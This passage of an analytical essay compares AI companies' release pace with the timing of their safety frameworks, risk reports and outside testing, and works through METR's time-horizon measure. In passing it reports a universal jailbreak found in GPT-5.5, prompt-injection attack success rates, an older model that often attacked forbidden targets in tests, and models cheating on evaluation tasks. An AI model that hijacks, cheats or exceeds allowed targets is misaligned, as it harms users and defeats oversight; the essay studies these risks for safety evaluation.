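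One of Zhu's main examples is also open to question. Zhu codes Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause as silently weakened in version 2.0, which says that Anthropic will "act promptly to reduce interim risk" if it can't put the required safeguards in place immediately. But Anthropic said in its changelog that it was keeping its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, and version 2.2 still required it to pause training in some circumstances. Another coder might reasonably have coded the revision as a change in how the pause worked.

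All these figures describe published text. xAI may still run MASK before every release, and a company with a strict rule in its framework may ignore it. Zhu does not claim that the companies hid anything. People who write changelogs tend to describe the changes they intended and may not notice others.

### When a company should drop a rule

Companies weakened some rules because the rules didn't work. Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months. In 2024 the company finished a round three days late, then extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had forced staff to put frequency ahead of quality. The same policy required a sixfold safety buffer, so that tests would give warning well before a model reached a dangerous level. Anthropic dropped the figure because it couldn't reliably predict when a model would reach that level.

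Zhu's method can't distinguish these cases from ones where a company gives up a useful protection. A weaker promise may even be more honest, and Williams and Freund came to accept version 3.0 of the RSP for roughly that reason. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on that version, notes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments, but he concedes that it was easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast".

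This is a good defence of changing a rule, but not of failing to tell readers about the change. Anthropic described the longer test interval in its changelog and briefly gave its reasons, so people who disagreed could argue with them. In February 2026 Microsoft went from promising to review its framework every six months to every twelve. In its changelog, it said only that it was "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". The European Code requires a review at least every twelve months, so Microsoft cut its commitment to the minimum. It may have had a good reason, but readers can't tell from "adjusting" that the reviews will be less frequent.

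Zhu proposes that the law should require companies to list every material change and its direction. California and the EU already require companies to explain their revisions, but the explanation can be general. A redline would give readers most of this information, although they would still have to work out which edits matter. The redline for RSP 3.1 has fifteen marked passages, six of them purely editorial, while a list of the material changes would have had five entries.

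## The pace of releases against the pace of safety work

AI companies release models much more often than they rewrite their safety frameworks. A good framework should last for several models, so this difference doesn't make the releases careless. But a risk assessment describes the models that existed at the time, and goes out of date as better ones arrive. How fast that happens depends on how often companies release models, how much better each one is and how often they repeat their safety work.

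### Flagship releases since January 2025

A model counts as a flagship in the table if it had a new version number, was the company's most capable general-purpose model on sale, and was available to ordinary customers or businesses. This excludes cheaper models such as GPT-6 Sol, specialised ones such as GPT-5.3-Codex, and models for selected organisations, such as Claude Mythos Preview.

| Company | 2025 | 2026, to early December | Median interval |
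|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5: Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 Feb), Opus 4 (22 May), Opus 4.1 (5 Aug), Sonnet 4.5 (29 Sep), Opus 4.5 (24 Nov) | 6: Opus 4.6 (5 Feb), Opus 4.7 (16 Apr), Opus 4.8 (28 May), Fable 5 (9 Jun), Fable 5.1 (1 Sep), Fable 5.2 (9 Nov) | 10 weeks |
| OpenAI | 5: GPT-4.5 (27 Feb), o3 (16 Apr), GPT-5 (7 Aug), GPT-5.1 (12 Nov), GPT-5.2 (11 Dec) | 5: GPT-5.4 (5 Mar), GPT-5.5 (23 Apr), GPT-5.6 Sol (by July), GPT-6 Astra (3 Sep), GPT-6.2 Astra (by early December) | 7 to 12 weeks |
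| Google | 3: Gemini 2.0 Pro (5 Feb), Gemini 2.5 Pro (25 Mar), Gemini 3 Pro (18 Nov) | At least 3: Gemini 3.1 Pro (19 Feb), Gemini 4 Argon (13 Oct), Gemini 4 Carbon (10 Nov) | About 13 weeks |

OpenAI's median is a range because the exact dates of two models are uncertain. Google may have released another flagship between February and October 2026, which would put its median between 10 and 15 weeks.

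By this count, the pace hardly changed. Anthropic went from five flagships to six, and OpenAI stayed at five. The growth was in other models. systems-analysis.ru's *Anthropic's large language models* describes three sizes of Claude, from Haiku (the cheapest) through Sonnet to Opus, with the Mythos class, which includes Fable, added above them in June 2026. Anthropic released seven public models in 2025 and twelve in 2026, when the median interval between releases was three weeks. In the autumn of 2026, it launched Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 within 15 days.

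Features arrive faster still. Between 1 and 30 October 2026, OpenAI published 19 entries in the ChatGPT release notes, on 14 days. Five concerned billing, usage limits or eligibility, such as a new way to pay in Vietnam. The other 14 changed what the product does, about one change every two days. Four of these introduced new or updated models. The rest included scanning paper documents with a phone and connecting ChatGPT to a user's iCloud mail and calendar. The notes for 29 September alone have 16 entries, including the one for dots.

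Some of these changes came with a safety document. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a system card for the new voice model, an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra and an October update for GPT-6 Sol and Luna. On the day it launched dots, OpenAI also added an appendix on them to Astra's system card. The page lists no separate document for the ten October changes that didn't involve a model.

### Intervals between safety assessments

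OpenAI published its current Preparedness Framework in April 2025, the month it released o3, and has released eight more flagship models since. Google has revised its framework about every seven months since February 2025, and Anthropic revised its policy five times between May 2025 and July 2026. Frequent revisions don't necessarily show that a company is more careful, since companies weakened, removed or moved the commitment in three quarters of the changes that Zhu traced.

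Risk assessments are a better comparison. Anthropic published its Risk Reports in February and August 2026 and released five public models between the two. Each launch also has its own system card, which builds on the periodic reports. The system card for Fable 5.1, which launched 18 days after the August report, cites that report to explain why Anthropic had become less certain about its models' behaviour. The report's evidence ended on 15 July, 48 days before the launch. At launch, Fable 5.1 and its restricted counterpart had the strongest cyber capabilities of any model the company had released.

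Anthropic also closed seven of the goals on its Frontier Safety Roadmap in the nine months to 24 November, and released ten public models in the same period. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because the goals range from an internal report to an automated attacker. Still, they show that several models will usually come out during one substantial safety project. Anthropic set its red-teaming goal in February and met it in October, releasing four new flagship models in the meantime.

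### Days and hours for outside testers

According to the reference site Longterm Wiki, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the testing of some models from months to days. The evidence from 2026 is patchy but doesn't suggest that testing periods have returned to months. Apollo Research had three days to test Astra. For other tests, the published figure is the amount of work, not the length of access. For example, Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1, which could be three people for three days or one person for two weeks.

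The UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed that the launch version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had verified, but the Institute couldn't properly test that version. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT on 23 April 2026, and Transformer concluded that nobody outside the company knew whether the model's safeguards were good enough.

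Some tests can't be done in three days. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that one of its standard evaluations takes at least one to two weeks. Staff first work out how to get the best performance from the model, then run it about 1,000 times, six times per task. In theory the runs take a day, but the software breaks, some tasks need fixing, and several people have to check whether the model cheated.

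METR's results therefore often come out after the launch. It published a figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 one day after release, but took 15 days for Opus 4.6, 25 for Opus 4.5 and 77 for Gemini 3 Pro. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro 16 days after METR had published its figure for Gemini 3 Pro. METR has too few staff to cover everything, and in May 2026 it still had no figure for Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, both released in April. (These delays aren't a measure of how long METR had the models, since it may start work before a launch and publish much later.)

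The biggest change since 2025 is that some outside testing no longer depends on a launch, because the embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI can study a company between releases. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, which evaluators could hardly have worked out from a few days with a finished model. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions about risk and say what kind of evidence was missing, but readers can't check much of the reasoning.

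### How METR measures progress

METR's time horizon measures how difficult a task an AI model can complete. METR pays skilled people, mostly software engineers and specialists in machine learning or cybersecurity, to do a set of tasks, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it is predicted to complete half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to how long the task takes people, not how long the model works. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

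METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, H is the horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose H is 2 hours and b is 1. The model then completes a 2-hour task 50 per cent of the time, a 30-minute task 80 per cent of the time and an 8-hour task 20 per cent of the time.

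The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. METR needed the harder tasks because its older set gave unreliable results above 16 hours.

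The doubling time has been fairly stable, though it depends on the tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, its estimate for the period since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR also treats the human times as exact, even when few people attempted a task or none succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), by a pseudonymous blogger, tested how much this affects the results. It found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

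### What a six-month gap means

If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of 2^(m / 3.6) in m months. The table shows this growth for some of the intervals in companies' plans and in the law.

| Interval | Example | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks | Anthropic's median gap between flagships | 1.6 times |
| 3 months | Shortest interval between Anthropic's Risk Reports | 1.8 times |
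| 6 months | Longest interval between Anthropic's Risk Reports | 3.2 times |
| 7 months | Google's framework revisions | 3.8 times |
| 12 months | Framework reviews in California, audits in Illinois | 10 times |

If Anthropic published a Risk Report when its best model had a horizon of 20 hours and waited six months to publish the next one, its best model would have a horizon of about 63 hours just before the new report. If it waited three months, the horizon would be about 36 hours. To keep the horizon from growing by more than half between reports, a company would have to publish one about every nine weeks, which is close to how often Anthropic releases flagship models.

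Uncertainty in the doubling time changes this result only moderately. If the true figure is 10 per cent shorter or longer than 3.6 months, the six-month factor becomes about 3.6 or 2.9. An error in the horizon itself doesn't change the factor, because it shifts both numbers by the same proportion. But it matters a lot to a company predicting when a model will cross a threshold. At this rate of progress, an error of 2.3 times moves the date by more than four months, which is longer than most gaps between flagship releases.

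The trend could also speed up. METR's heavily redacted study found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review. If the pace doubled across the industry, the time horizon would double every 1.8 months and grow tenfold in six months. A half-yearly report would then be as outdated as a yearly one is now. Anthropic writes in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that "speed itself could become an important risk factor", because automated research could advance faster than governance and safety measures.

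### Why task length is only a rough guide to risk

A model with three times the time horizon of another isn't three times as dangerous, and tripling the horizon may not always represent the same improvement in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Today's models are well past 30 minutes, so each doubling probably represents more progress than some of the early ones did.

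A 50 per cent success rate is also the wrong threshold for many risks. A hospital that lets a model change prescriptions needs it to succeed nearly always, so a long horizon at 50 per cent would exaggerate the model's usefulness there. But an attacker may need to succeed only once. In the invented example above, the model completes an 8-hour task 20 per cent of the time. If that task is a break-in and the attacker can try ten times, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89 per cent.

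That calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but often they aren't. METR found that among tasks close to GPT-5's time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying helps the attacker only with the last group.

METR's tasks are also neater than most real work. They have clear instructions and a result that a computer can check, and models do worse when tasks are messier or when people judge the whole result. A plot to release a pathogen would involve suppliers, laboratory equipment and secrecy, which have little to do with fixing software. The measure is more relevant to cyberattacks, since some of the tasks are in cybersecurity.

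Most importantly, the horizon doesn't measure how a model will behave or how well its safeguards work. Astra was much better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol, yet in OpenAI's tests it left alone the forbidden targets that the older model often attacked. The horizon is useful here mainly for showing how quickly an old assessment stops describing the latest models. The assessment itself is still needed to establish how dangerous those models are.

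### Whether faster releases are less safe

A company can release models more often without making faster progress. If its models improve tenfold in a year, it could release that improvement in one step or in five steps of about 1.6 times each. The five steps can be seen as a kind of staged release. Each model is closer to one the company has already tested and watched in use, and staff have fewer changes to search through if something goes wrong.

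When a model update is small, it is reasonable to reuse earlier safety work. In August 2026 OpenAI updated two GPT-5.6 models, checked them against its capability thresholds and kept the safeguards described in the GPT-5.6 system card. It tested dangerous capabilities at the highest reasoning setting, to find the most the models could do. It tested ordinary safety at the lowest setting, which most people use. Repeating every experiment for such an update would take staff away from more serious problems.

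If a company compares each model only with the one before, it may never see a step large enough to justify a full assessment, even though three steps of 1.6 times multiply to about a fourfold improvement. Anthropic's rule guards against this by requiring the company to compare a new model with those whose risks it has already analysed in public. The rule still depends on what Anthropic considers "significantly more capable".

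A newer model can also be safer than the one it replaces. In OpenAI's automated tests of prompt injection, Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of attacks through outside content, compared with 96.23 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. At those rates, 21 of every 10,000 attacks would succeed against Astra and 377 against Sol. Delaying Astra would therefore have left customers for longer with a model that attackers could hijack more easily. But an attacker who does hijack Astra controls a more capable model, so its greater resistance doesn't justify an earlier release on its own.

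Automation may help testing keep up with releases. Anthropic's automated attacker takes only a day or two, so the company could run it several times between releases three weeks apart. But this speeds up a kind of test that people had already designed. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. Companies can therefore automate existing tests, but they still depend on a small number of people to think of what those tests miss. Old tests also become too easy as models improve. OpenAI dropped two of its earlier prompt injection tests because recent models almost always pass them.

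Limited staff attention is probably the strongest reason to worry about speed. If one team needed two weeks for a full assessment, it would need six weeks for the three models that Anthropic launched within 15 days. The company can start early, hire a second team or reuse results, but somebody still has to read the findings and decide whether to act on them. Mistakes do get through, as when OpenAI misconfigured its evaluation of Astra on HealthBench, a test of how models answer questions about health. It corrected the scores on 22 September, 19 days after Astra went on sale. There is no evidence that haste caused the error or that the error hurt anyone, but an extra week of checking might have caught it.

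Features add a different problem because they can interact. The 14 product changes in October make 91 possible pairs (14 × 13 / 2), not counting combinations with older features. Most pairs are harmless. A document scanner and a new voice, for example, are unlikely to cause trouble together. But a feature that reads incoming email exposes the model to prompt injection, and a feature that lets the model act for the user gives the attacker a way to do damage. A company that tests each feature alone could miss the risk of combining them.

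Some failures also take a long time to appear. Astra's browser attack in OpenAI's test took 41 hours. A tester with three days of access could watch one such attempt and begin a second, or run many at once and have little time to study them. Other failures, such as a person becoming emotionally dependent on a chatbot, take months of ordinary use to develop. No realistic delay before launch would reveal all of these, so a company that releases quickly needs to monitor carefully afterwards and be willing to withdraw a feature.

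Companies can also differ a lot in caution while releasing models at the same pace. Anthropic and OpenAI released their flagships two days apart in September 2026. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* describes how Anthropic relaxed safeguards that customers had complained about, while OpenAI limited Astra's strongest abilities and warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. Google published its model card 22 days late in 2025 but on the day of general release in 2026, even though it released its last two flagships only four weeks apart.

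The number of releases is weak evidence of carelessness. The growing gap between what models can do and what the most recent thorough assessment covered is a better reason for concern. Frequent releases widen that gap if they take time from the people who would otherwise do the next assessment. The companies publish too little to show how often this happens.

### Measurements that would help decide

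The most useful figures would be how long the final version of a model existed before launch and how much of that time outside testers had it. Testers may learn more from three days with the version customers receive than from three weeks with an early one. It would help if every system card included both figures and whether outsiders were able to test the final safeguards, which the Institute couldn't do properly for GPT-5.5.

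Companies could publish when testers found each serious problem. If testers found 20 in the first week, 8 in the second, 3 in the third and 1 in the fourth, another week of testing would probably achieve little. If they found 10 every week and the company launched after the fourth, it stopped testing because of its schedule. Companies should continue the record after launch, adjusting the number of serious problems for how much people used the model.

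Comparing the failures that appear after small updates with those that appear after major releases would test the claim that small updates need little new testing. If small updates cause nearly as many serious failures, companies are reusing too many earlier test results. Counting new tools and connections separately would help, since an update can give a model access to a bank account without changing the model itself.

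Testing the claim about automation requires comparing the problems that automated systems and human testers find. If automated systems find most of the serious problems that human testers later find independently, companies can rely on them to keep up with frequent releases. If people keep finding new kinds of failure that automation missed, the number of skilled testers limits how fast a company can release models with the same level of care. Companies could also publish how many skilled testers they have, how many releases each team handled, and how many safety alerts were still awaiting human review on launch day.
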